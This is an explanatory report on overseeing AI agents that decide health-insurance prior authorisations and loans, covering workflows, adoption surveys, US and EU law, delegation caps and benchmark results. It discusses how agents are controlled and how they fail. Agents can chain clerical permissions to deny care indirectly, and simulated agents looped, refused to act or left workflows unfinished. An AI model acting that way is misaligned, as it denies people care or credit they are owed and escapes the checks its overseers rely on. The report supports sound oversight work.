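# Oversight and accountability for long-running AI agents in insurance authorisation and credit decisions

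## How authorisation and loan files are decided, and what an agent changes

Prior authorisation is the approval that a health insurer requires before a treatment as a condition of paying for it. It is part of utilisation management, the insurer's process for judging whether requested care is medically necessary and covered. The counterpart in lending is underwriting, the assessment of whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. In both, staff read a file of evidence about one person, compare it with written rules and issue a decision on care or credit that the person may badly need. An adverse decision is a denial, a partial approval or an offer on worse terms than requested.

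Lenders have used predictive software for decades, but AI agents are newer. An agent pursues a goal through many steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools such as databases, web portals and e-mail. The deployer is the insurer, lender or public programme that uses the agent, and the vendor is the company that supplies it or runs it for the deployer. Overseeing an agent means limiting what it may decide, testing it, reviewing its work, keeping records, hearing appeals and settling who pays when it is wrong. Most evidence from live use concerns simpler prediction tools or AI-assisted review, while most of what researchers know about long-running agents comes from simulations.

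### A prior-authorisation request

Suppose a doctor orders genomic sequencing for a patient who may have hereditary breast cancer. In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) built a simulated clinic and insurer around cases like this. They wrote the simulation's handbook with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine, and the workflow follows US practice.

The doctor's staff check that the patient's plan covers the test, pull the relevant notes from the chart and submit them with the request. At the insurer, an intake worker registers the request, confirms that the patient is a member and finds the plan's policy on that test. A nurse then checks the notes for evidence that the patient meets each of the policy's criteria. If information is missing, such as the ages at which relatives fell ill, the insurer puts the case on hold and asks for it. A nurse can usually approve a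 request that meets the criteria. A request that seems to fall short goes to a physician at the insurer, who may discuss it with the ordering doctor in a peer-to-peer call before deciding. The insurer then sends out a decision letter. After a denial, the patient or the doctor can appeal, and a reviewer who took no part in the first decision reads the file. The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that are reversed.

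People needed 21 steps on average, and never more than 40, to finish one of Chen and colleagues' cases. That is not many, but the steps draw on a handbook of 1,290 documents, and a case can have any of 29 statuses. Every handoff is also final, so nobody can edit the nurse's review once she has routed the case.

### A mortgage application

A US mortgage file starts with a standard form on which borrowers report their employment, assets and debts. Lenders also ask for bank statements to support what borrowers report. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the underwriter's job as reconciling the form with the statements, then checking the result against the guidelines of bodies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders.

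The benchmark uses synthetic files, each with 60 days of transactions, but its questions are ones that loan officers asked a chatbot in live use. They ask whether the payroll deposits match the employer named on the form, which deposits count as large, and whether a joint account belongs partly to someone who is not on the application. Banks do not describe transactions in a standard way, so even totalling a borrower's unsecured loans takes careful reading. Some items call for judgement, such as whether a monthly Venmo payment to a roommate counts as rent. When the form and the statements disagree, the loan officer asks the borrower for an explanation or another document, and this can happen more than once. The underwriter then approves the loan, refuses it or offers other terms.

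Han (2026) notes in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* that machine learning already drives the allocation of credit. When lenders had to show how they reached a refusal, they have traditionally pointed to a human underwriter or rerun a fixed model.

### Four kinds of software

People call all of the following "AI", which causes a good deal of confusion in the adoption figures further on.

A rule engine applies if-then rules that people wrote. Anyone with access can read the rule and see why it fired.

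A score model returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models generally don't change until their developers update them, and that the same inputs produce the same output each time. The software at the centre of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth is a model of this kind. It predicted how long patients would need care after leaving hospital.

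A language model reads documents and drafts text, such as a summary of the notes with a recommendation. It samples its output from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same file can give different answers. Many financial firms first deployed language models as "copilots", which leave the final action to an employee.

An agent gets a goal instead of a question. It breaks the goal into smaller tasks, picks and calls tools, checks the results and revises its plan. It usually contains a language model and may also call a rule engine or a score model.

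| System | On the sequencing request | On the mortgage file |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | Checks that the plan covers the test and that the form is complete | Flags a loan whose repayments exceed a set share of income |
| Score model | Estimates how likely the request is to meet the criteria | Estimates the chance of default |
| Language model | Drafts a recommendation for the nurse | Drafts a credit memo for the underwriter |
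| Agent | Finds missing notes, writes to the doctor's office, routes the case and, if the insurer permits, decides it | Requests documents, reconciles them, runs the score model and, if the lender permits, approves or refuses |

### What the agent adds

A scoring model uses inputs that someone fixed in advance, while an agent chooses which information to gather. On the sequencing request, it may open the latest clinic note, find nothing about relatives, and either search older notes or recommend a denial for lack of evidence. On the mortgage, it may accept a $9,000 deposit as savings or ask where the money came from. The file that a person later reviews contains what the agent chose to gather, so it can look complete and consistent even if the agent never opened a relevant note.

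The agent also carries its own notes forward. Both files are long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps, often over hours or days, so early mistakes can affect later steps. If the agent notes on Monday that the borrower's second job has ended, it may calculate income on Wednesday from that note instead of the payslip. The agent's working memory is also limited. When Chen and colleagues gave one agent a queue of 25 authorisation cases, its software condensed the earlier material four to six times in a session, and details could be lost each time. Much of the later argument about oversight therefore depends on the case record, which is the stored evidence of what an agent saw, did and decided in one case, and who approved it.

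An agent can also deal with the other people involved by writing to the doctor's office for records, answering the borrower's questions about progress or, at least in the simulation, taking part in the peer-to-peer call. The replies it gets depend on how it asks. A vague request for supporting documents may bring forty pages without the one that matters, and delay the patient by a week.

Some steps cannot be undone, and the simulation enforces this strictly. Real insurers can reopen a case and real lenders can reconsider, but by then the patient may have cancelled the appointment, or the seller may have accepted another buyer's offer. A nurse who sees a bad draft on her screen loses only a few minutes, but sending the same text to the patient in a letter denies the request.

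How much of this matters depends on how much authority the deployer gives the agent. Han distinguishes agents that assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In lending, their tasks range from fetching credit data to approving, denying or pricing the loan. The same underlying model may be used at every level. At the middle levels, the main safeguard is human review, in which a person examines the agent's proposed decision and can change it. Its best-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

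### The case for agents, and the harms

Manual review is slow, and patients have to wait for it. Insurers told US state regulators that they give about 20% of approvals on complete files within minutes and expect to reach 80% in 2027, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards*. That promise depends on better data standards as well as AI, so agents may deserve only part of the credit if insurers keep it. In lending, Toles and colleagues call the analysis of bank statements difficult and tedious, and manual review costly. Some of the people Quick and colleagues interviewed think that cheap, reliable automation could make very small loans worth offering. Agent fees look modest, at an average of $6.47 a case for the most successful agent in Chen and colleagues' simulation, but a low fee saves nothing if the answer is wrong.

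Human decisions are also inconsistent. Two nurses can read the same chart differently, and so can the same nurse on different days. This is a good argument for rule engines and score models, which treat identical files identically, but a weaker one for agents. That same agent, running on a model from early 2026, solved 28.0% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1) but only 18.7% in all three of three attempts (pass^3). Newer models may well do better, but a deployer that wants consistency has to measure it.

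There are three harms to weigh against these gains. The most obvious is a wrong refusal or approval, as when an insurer refuses a test that meets its own criteria or a lender approves a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

Delaying or denying what someone is due is a separate harm, since even a request that the insurer eventually grants may be approved too late. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to US insurance legislators, cited a survey by the health-research organisation KFF of patients whose insurers had denied claims. Of these patients, 26% reported significant treatment delays, 24% could not get the recommended care and 24% reported a decline in health. The survey does not separate denials involving AI from others, but it shows how much is at stake when a claim is denied. Carroll also reported that 61% of physicians were concerned that AI increases denials or will do so, though this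 figure does not measure denials themselves.

The last harm is unfair treatment of groups. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group more than others. An agent can introduce it in more ways than a score model can, because it can also ask one group for more paperwork or interpret the same bank statement less favourably when it comes from that group.

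### How far insurers have gone

Of 93 US health insurers surveyed, 84% reported using AI or machine learning, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). This is the most quoted figure for health insurance, and it comes from a survey published in 2025 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators. Sixteen states ran the survey under their legal powers of examination, so it deserves more trust than a voluntary poll.

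The 84% figure is still poor evidence about who or what denies care, because it covers every use of AI, including marketing and fraud detection. The definition of AI was also broad. Humphreys (2025) notes in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that it included generalised linear models, a family of ordinary statistical formulas that insurers would hardly have called AI ten years ago.

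Of the 76 surveyed companies that sold individual major medical insurance, 71% were using or exploring AI for utilisation management and 68% for approving prior authorisations. Humphreys lists 52 companies under approvals and 9 under denials. Because 52 is 68% of 76, these counts must include insurers that were only exploring AI. The 9 companies under denials, about 12% of the 76, were therefore either using AI to deny requests or considering it. For systems already in production, prior authorisation came last of ten business areas, at 29% against 70% for utilisation management, though Humphreys does not make clear what these percentages are shares of. Several of the other uses that insurers named were clerical, such as checking whether medical records were complete or extracting text from scanned documents.

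The gap between 52 and 9 is only partly reassuring, because if software approves the easy requests, the ones left for the nurse already look doubtful when they arrive. The regulators also did not learn how much the models decide; Humphreys lists "the level of decision-making" among the things still to explore. The survey does not cover agents separately. Some evidence from live use of AI in prior authorisation now comes from a trial in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

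### How far lenders have gone

More than 85% of large banks under European supervision use some form of AI, the European Central Bank (ECB) said in February 2026. The summer before, its supervisors held workshops with 13 banks chosen because they already used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) records that ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring and that none used generative AI for it, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. *AI's impact on banking*, by Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), reports that the scoring models were mostly based on decision trees and that no bank let its models keep learning after deployment. People made the lending decisions, except on some small retail loans. But banks meant different things by a human in the loop, and in some cases it meant only explaining the decision to a customer who asked.

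This is a small, self-reported sample that is more than a year old, and British figures are older still. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms said they used AI. The Stack reported that only one use case in 50 involved fully autonomous decision-making, and that most were in functions of low importance. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority are running a new survey, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

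The numbers are much higher in 2026 surveys with questions specifically about agents. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52% of financial firms were at least piloting agentic AI and 23% had gone past the pilot stage. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) found that nearly a third of the AI use cases banks disclosed in the first quarter were agentic, up from 15% a quarter earlier.

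The two sets of figures can both be right, because they were collected at different times and measure different things. The European supervisors asked how banks score borrowers, while the later surveys count agents used for any purpose. Agents are mostly used for work other than scoring borrowers. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the Cambridge survey were back-office functions, and Evident's agentic cases are concentrated in product and service operations. The Cambridge survey found 54% of firms at least piloting AI in credit risk modelling, but that figure covers every kind of AI, so it includes firms that use only a scoring model.

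Firms also claim more about agents than anyone can check. Quick and colleagues found people using "agent" for chatbots that give advice but cannot act on it. The Cambridge researchers warn that the respondents behind their profitability figures were probably the people championing AI inside their firms, and 55% of firms said they find AI's value hard to measure. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking claims of adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the returns. According to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the research firm Gartner had forecast that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. That forecast came true months early under some definitions of "agent" and cannot be tested under others.

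Closer to the lending decision, banks now let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Toles and colleagues write that mortgage firms have begun to use agents alongside human loan officers, and they took their questions from a live assistant that answers queries about a file. None of these lending or insurance surveys counts the refusals that an agent issued without a person's approval.

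## Deciding which steps an agent may take alone

For every step in a file, from the smallest to refusing an applicant, the deployer must decide whether the agent may act alone, needs a person's approval first, or may not take the step at all. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, argues that accountable people must make these decisions in advance, record them as policy and revisit them as conditions change. The agent should not make them in the middle of a case, because the misreading that makes an action harmful can also make it look routine to the agent.

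### Sorting the steps

The obvious test is whether anyone can undo the step. If the agent looks up the wrong policy, a colleague can correct the mistake before the insurer sends anything out. After other steps, such as sending a denial letter, staff can correct the record but cannot undo the consequences.

Who an error harms also matters. If an agent wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses money and has good reason to look for the mistake. If it wrongly refuses one, the patient goes without care or pays for it, and the insurer records a saving. A deployer that sorts steps by how much an error would cost it will therefore closely check approvals but rarely check refusals.

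The remaining test is how soon someone would notice a mistake. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes a design for controlling groups of agents at banks. It assumes that monitors can detect a problem and reduce an agent's authority before serious harm occurs. That is often not true in lending, where a bad loan can look fine until the borrower misses a payment months later. A wrongful refusal may never be discovered, because the lender doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

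The deployer has to check sequences of steps as well as individual steps. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that individually valid permissions can add up to a chain of actions that nobody authorised. Suppose an insurer lets its agent ask for missing notes and close any authorisation request that stays incomplete for 14 days. Each permission looks clerical, but together they let the agent turn down a scan by asking for a document that the doctor's office doesn't have.

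### Why a machine may approve but not deny

Many rules for health insurers let software approve care but require a person to deny it. One proposal before the Minnesota Legislature would have gone much further by prohibiting AI in utilisation review, requiring physicians to attest in writing that they had not used it, and voiding any denial that broke the rule. The version that advanced in 2026 let insurers use AI to process claims and approve care but required a person to make any denial, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Priority AI Utilization Review Language Heads to Conference Committee* (2026). The governor signed it on 27 May. A licensed physician must now review and issue every adverse decision, according to the association's *Key MMA Priorities Signed into Law by Gov. Walz*.

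Insurers raised few objections to the narrower rule. AHIP, their national trade association, urged a Minnesota House committee to reject a broader bill because it would have kept AI out of administrative tasks. But AHIP agreed that a clinical professional should always review a potential denial when clinical factors are involved. A representative of the state's nonprofit insurers said those insurers already did this, as state law required (Minnesota House, 2026).

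The tests above support letting an agent approve requests alone but not deny them. A patient who gets a quick approval has nothing to appeal, and a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. A mistaken denial harms a patient who had no say in choosing the software. Automatic approval also keeps most of the speed that insurers promise.

Under this rule, an agent can still delay a case by asking for another document. Laws in Iowa and Washington cover delays as well as denials when AI is the sole basis for them. Many laws also prohibit only *sole* reliance on AI, so an agent may still write the whole denial for a clinician to sign. How much protection that signature gives depends on whether reviewers catch errors.

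The reasoning also applies poorly to lending. An unaffordable loan harms the borrower, so a lender cannot assume that approval is harmless. A credit agent that may approve loans alone needs limits on its approvals too.

### What US health insurance law reserves for people

KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that federal regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 restrict how Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, decide medical necessity. The plans cannot use software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The rules for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, do not mention AI in this context, but when a managed-care plan denies services, they require "an individual" with suitable expertise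 to make the decision.

The best-known state law, California's SB 1120, took effect in January 2025. It prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. Insurers may still use AI in the review if it takes account of the patient's own history and they periodically check its accuracy. Four more states passed laws against AI denials in 2025. Arizona's law requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer refuses it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department.

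States set different requirements for the person who decides. Washington requires the reviewer to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Utah requires independent medical judgement and bars reliance solely on recommendations from any other source. Georgia's law is unusually explicit in permitting AI to participate in decision-making, but a clinical peer must take part in the review and the AI system cannot supersede that peer's judgement. These requirements are stronger protections than a rule that a human must be involved somewhere, because they specify what the reviewer has to do.

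KFF found nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026, Digital Health Insights reported. By December 2026, the number had risen to at least 14. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists 13: Alabama, Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. It omits Minnesota, which also has such a law. The new laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

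Any count of such states depends on the definition. RISE Health includes Illinois for a 2026 law on downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower-paying billing code than the one the doctor submitted. Illinois would also qualify because, according to KFF, it separately requires a clinical peer to make medical-necessity denials. Indiana restricts AI in downcoding but not in prior authorisation. The *state ai health tracker* points out that New York requires a clinical peer for every denial but doesn't mention AI. An agent therefore can't issue a denial alone in New York, just as it can't in California.

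The largest gap concerns employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, usually hiring an insurer to administer the plan. Most workers with coverage through an employer are in such self-insured plans. When a private employer sets one up, the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) generally exempts it from state insurance law, and KFF expects ERISA to override state AI rules on claims review as well. Washington's law might therefore not guarantee a clinician's decision to patients in these plans, even when the same company must provide one to patients it insures directly.

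ERISA requires "full and fair" review of claims, but KFF notes that no federal guidance explains what this means when AI does the reviewing. The Department of Labor has brought one case on this point, against a large claims administrator that it accused of denying claims automatically and in bulk, though not necessarily with AI. The administrator settled and paid into a fund for the people affected, so no court decided how much individual attention the law requires.

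Other routes may close some of the gap. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials, but the pledge is voluntary, and a year later some insurers chose not to sign its update (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*). A state can also set terms for the coverage it buys for its own employees, as Connecticut did in September 2026 (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Private employers could write similar terms into their contracts with administrators without any action by a state legislature.

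### Credit decisions and the European rules

US federal law allows a lender to let software refuse a loan without a person's approval, provided the lender complies with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act prohibits discrimination and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where national or EU law authorises it, or where the person has given explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to health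 data, which an insurance authorisation agent can hardly avoid using. The insurer needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Lenders used to argue that Article 22 did not apply if an employee made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, and it replied that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant credit. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

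The ruling concerned a scoring model run by an outside company, but its reasoning seems to fit agents well. If a vendor's agent recommends refusal and the lender's staff nearly always follow such recommendations, the recommendation may count as the decision. Adding an employee at the end of the process would not take the lender or the vendor outside Article 22 unless that employee really decides.

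The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, avoids some of this argument. It has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most personal loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Borrowers can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee also took part. This intervention includes an explanation, a chance for the borrower to give their own view and a review of the decision. But the borrower has to ask for it, so the directive allows an agent to refuse credit before a person looks at the case.

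The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what a system is for. Its high-risk class includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. That wording does not obviously cover prior authorisation, so an agent that decides whether a health policy pays for a scan may be outside the class, unless it helps a public authority decide who is entitled to healthcare. A lender might also try to use the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, for example if its agent only collects documents, but the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

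Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of this requires a person to approve each case, so a lender's agent could satisfy Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR by refusing applicants on its own when no valid exception applies.

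These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A European lender that deploys an agent today is therefore subject to the GDPR and the credit directive, and has about a year to prepare for the AI Act duties.

Britain has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on these decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A lender can now make a significant decision automatically without relying on one of the old exceptions, provided that it tells the applicant, hears their objections and offers human intervention. The stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive categories of data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without *meaningful* human involvement, so a hurried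 click on a recommendation may not count as a human decision in Britain either.

### The fight over federal override in the US

Some of the state laws above may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Earlier that year, Republicans in Congress had tried and failed to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override state law in this way, though fear of a lawsuit may still lead states to weaken their rules.

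The only serious court test so far involved Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered consequential decisions such as lending and was not specific to health insurance. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the Act's algorithmic discrimination provisions violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. A federal court paused enforcement within days, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). Colorado then replaced the Act in May, before any court had ruled on the merits. The new version no longer requires deployers to manage risks and assess impacts, and it generally lets them notify consumers through a public website. Federal pressure may have changed the state law without overriding it, although Colorado's governor had wanted revisions from the start.

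In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

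Congress clearly has the power to pre-empt state AI laws, and its proposals have become narrower. A House draft in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The leading bill at the end of November, H.R. 9925, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it expressly keeps state rules for deployers and users. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, also wants to let any more protective state law stand, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

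Federal action has not yet displaced any state law on AI in prior authorisation. Those laws regulate insurers, which are deployers rather than developers, so H.R. 9925 as written should not override them. A company that both builds an agent and uses it to review claims would be a harder case, because a court might treat it as a developer. For now, an insurer that ignores its state's law because it expects a federal override is taking a large risk.

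### Capping what an agent may do

The law sets few rules for the steps before a refusal, or for how large an approval an agent may give. Some researchers suggest fixed caps. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) calls its version bounded action authority. The deployer gives each action *a* a consequence value *v(a)*, usually in money. The agent may act alone only if *v(a)* ≤ *κ*, where *κ* is a ceiling set for that agent and setting. A person must approve any action above the ceiling.

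A second ceiling limits the total value of the agent's actions over a rolling period, because many small errors can do as much damage as one large one. Suppose a lender allows its agent to approve up to €5,000 per loan and €50,000 per day. After ten loans of €4,800, the agent has approved €48,000. An eleventh loan of the same size would be within the individual ceiling but exceed the daily one, so the agent must stop and wait for a review. Aldridge and Krawciw also say that the team that builds the agent should not set its ceilings alone, for much the same reason that traders should not set their own trading limits.

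The main advantage of the ceiling is that it limits the damage from a mistake however confident the agent is, and nobody has to know whether the agent is right. For example, an agent that has mistaken a loan from the borrower's cousin for a salary payment may be quite sure that the borrower can afford the new loan. A rule based on confidence would let that mistake through.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes "delegation envelopes". The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. In the version for uncertain cases, the agent must be confident enough that it has understood the task, has the evidence, has followed the procedure and has the institution's permission. More severe actions require more confidence. A lender might require 90% to request a payslip and 99% to grant a loan. This is more flexible than a fixed cap, but it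 works only if the confidence figures are accurate.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule that deployers can use: an agent should escalate if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. Any one condition is enough, so high confidence does not exempt an action that is irreversible or over the cost limit.

However, money is a poor measure of how much a refusal matters. Refusing a $40,000 operation costs the insurer nothing, so a cap expressed in payouts would let an agent refuse every operation. Aldridge and Krawciw allow for a severity scale for actions without a price. An insurer or lender would have to use that scale and score a refusal by what the applicant stands to lose.

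The main objection to caps is that they prevent some wrong decisions by the agent but create a queue for human review that makes many decisions late. Imagine an insurer that receives 1,000 requests a day and whose cap sends 300 of them to clinicians. If a review takes 15 minutes, eight clinicians working seven hours each can finish 224, leaving 76 unreviewed. After 20 working days the backlog is 1,520 cases, and a new request waits almost seven working days before anyone opens it. A Medicare Advantage plan has only seven calendar days to decide a standard request, so with this backlog it would miss many deadlines.

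Managers can clear the backlog by raising the cap or by cutting each review to about 11 minutes, but either change weakens the protection. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list unnecessary interventions, delay and lost business among the drawbacks to measure, and say that a deployer should narrow or abandon the proposed design if it does customers unacceptable harm.

The objection is a good reason to set caps and staffing together, but not to drop caps. A manager can count a queue and hire staff to handle it, but can't count wrongful refusals that nobody reviewed. Still, the evidence on both sides is thin. Aldridge and Krawciw rely on reasoning and on incidents in which chatbots committed firms to things the firms had not intended, and their two simulations concern other controls. It is still unknown how many errors a cap prevents in live lending or insurance, or how much delay it adds.

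### A delegation table for a scan and a loan

The table below applies all this to two invented cases. One is a request for a $900 knee scan under a state-regulated plan in Washington, where the insurer lets its agent approve scans up to $2,000. The other is an application for a €9,000 personal loan in an EU country, where the lender lets its agent approve up to €5,000.

| Step | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears an error, and when it shows | Who may act |
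|---|---|---|---|
| **Scan:** check membership and find the policy | Yes | Insurer or patient; at the next review | Agent alone |
| **Scan:** ask the doctor for missing notes | No, the lost days are gone | Patient; only if someone tracks the delay | Agent alone once; a nurse approves any second request |
| **Scan:** approve when the notes meet every criterion | Until the scan takes place | Mostly the insurer; when staff check a sample | Agent alone, under the cap |
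| **Scan:** close the request as incomplete | On paper, though the appointment may be lost | Patient; perhaps never | A nurse approves |
| **Scan:** deny, or approve a lesser service | In part, on appeal | Patient; perhaps never | Agent barred; a licensed clinician decides |
| **Loan:** compare bank statements with the form | Yes | Borrower and lender; perhaps not until default | Agent alone, with links to each entry it used |
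| **Loan:** ask about an unusual deposit | No, the lost days are gone | Borrower; only if someone tracks the delay | Agent alone, up to two questions |
| **Loan:** approve the €9,000 | For a short time, if the borrower withdraws | Borrower and lender; months later | An underwriter approves, because the sum is over the cap |
| **Loan:** refuse, or offer worse terms | In part, on review | Borrower; perhaps never | Agent proposes; an underwriter decides |
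| **Both:** change a criterion or the agent's own cap | In part | Every later applicant; slowly | Agent barred |

Of the rules in the table, Washington's law clearly requires only the one on denying the scan. The insurer chose to have a nurse approve closures because closing an incomplete file can deny care without anyone calling it a denial. It could defend a looser rule for second requests if its records showed that such requests rarely delayed a scan.

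EU law might allow the agent to refuse the loan alone if one of the GDPR's exceptions applied and the lender offered human intervention on request. In the table, an underwriter reviews every proposed refusal before it is made, because borrowers would ask for a review only if they suspected that something had gone wrong. This takes up underwriters' time, even on the many refusals that are plainly right. A lender with thousands of small applications a day may decide that this takes too much time, and would then depend much more heavily on testing the agent before launch and reviewing refusals afterwards.

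## Testing whether an agent handles whole cases correctly

Before an insurer or lender lets an agent approve cases alone, it needs to know how often the agent gets a whole case right. Accuracy on single questions predicts this poorly. All the evidence below comes from simulations and prepared test files, not from live decisions about patients or borrowers.

### How small errors add up

If a case takes *n* steps, and an agent gets each step right with independent probability *p*, its chance of completing the case without error is *pⁿ*. People averaged 21 steps in Chen and colleagues' simulated cases. Over that many steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete about 81% of cases without error, and one with 95% accuracy about 34%. To get 95% of 21-step cases right, a deployer needs about 99.76% accuracy per step, or one error in roughly 410 steps. Agents tend to take more steps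 than people. The most successful agent in the simulation averaged 76, and 99% accuracy per step over 76 steps gives an error-free case only 47% of the time.

The formula can underestimate an agent's performance, because the agent can correct a wrong turn and some mistakes do no harm. It can also overestimate performance, because early mistakes carry forward into later steps. Testers therefore need to score whole cases.

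In tests that score both individual steps and whole tasks, agents do much better on the steps. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) splits 135 administrative tasks, including prior authorisations and appeals, into 1,698 separate checks. Agents routinely passed 70% to 95% of the checks, according to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark. The best agent in the original paper finished 36.3% of the tasks. The gap is narrower for newer models doing ordinary office work. The analyst firm Signal65 found that a model that completed 98.6% of single jobs finished about 90% of five-step IT workflows.

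### Whole cases at a simulated insurer

Chen and colleagues released χ-Bench in May 2026. Its simulator reproduces 20 healthcare applications, which an agent operates through 87 software tools. In 25 of the 75 tasks, the agent works for a clinic requesting authorisation, and in another 25 it works for the insurer reviewing requests. The other 25 concern care management, in which a nurse phones high-risk patients and plans their care. The researchers tested 30 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that runs it, and gave each one three attempts at every task, for a total of 6,750 runs.

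A run must satisfy two graders to pass. A program checks the records the agent left behind for the correct final status, routing, and letters, and for any changes outside the agent's own case. A language model then judges whether the reasoning cites the right policy sections and fits the patient's chart. A run fails if any required item is missing, even if the decision about care was right. For example, an agent could correctly approve a scan but fail because it never sent the letter.

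Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall scores, passing 28.0% of single attempts (pass@1) and passing 18.7% of cases on all three attempts (pass^3). It did better on the insurer's side, where it passed 41.3% of single attempts. No configuration passed more than 29.3% on the clinic's side.

Scores also varied a lot with the correct outcome. Across all 30 configurations, agents passed about 31% of attempts at insurer-side cases that should have been approved and 17% of attempts at those that should have been denied. They passed about 3% when they should have put the case on hold and asked for missing information. Only five cases were of this kind, so the exact figure is unreliable. The low score still matters because deployers are likely to let agents ask for missing notes on their own.

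Chen and colleagues sorted the 5,886 failed runs by cause, relying partly on a language model's summaries. The last column below is derived from their counts for the insurer's side.

| Cause | What happened | All failures | Insurer-side failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgement | The agent saw the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion | 35.4% | 31.0% |
| Unfinished workflow | The agent never took a required step, such as submitting the case | 23.3% | 21.6% |
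| Stuck or stopped | The agent looped, refused to act or ran out of time | 15.6% | 10.7% |
| Misread policy | The agent misread the wording of a criterion | 13.2% | 16.5% |
| Misused tools | The agent sent a malformed or misdirected command | 10.7% | 18.2% |
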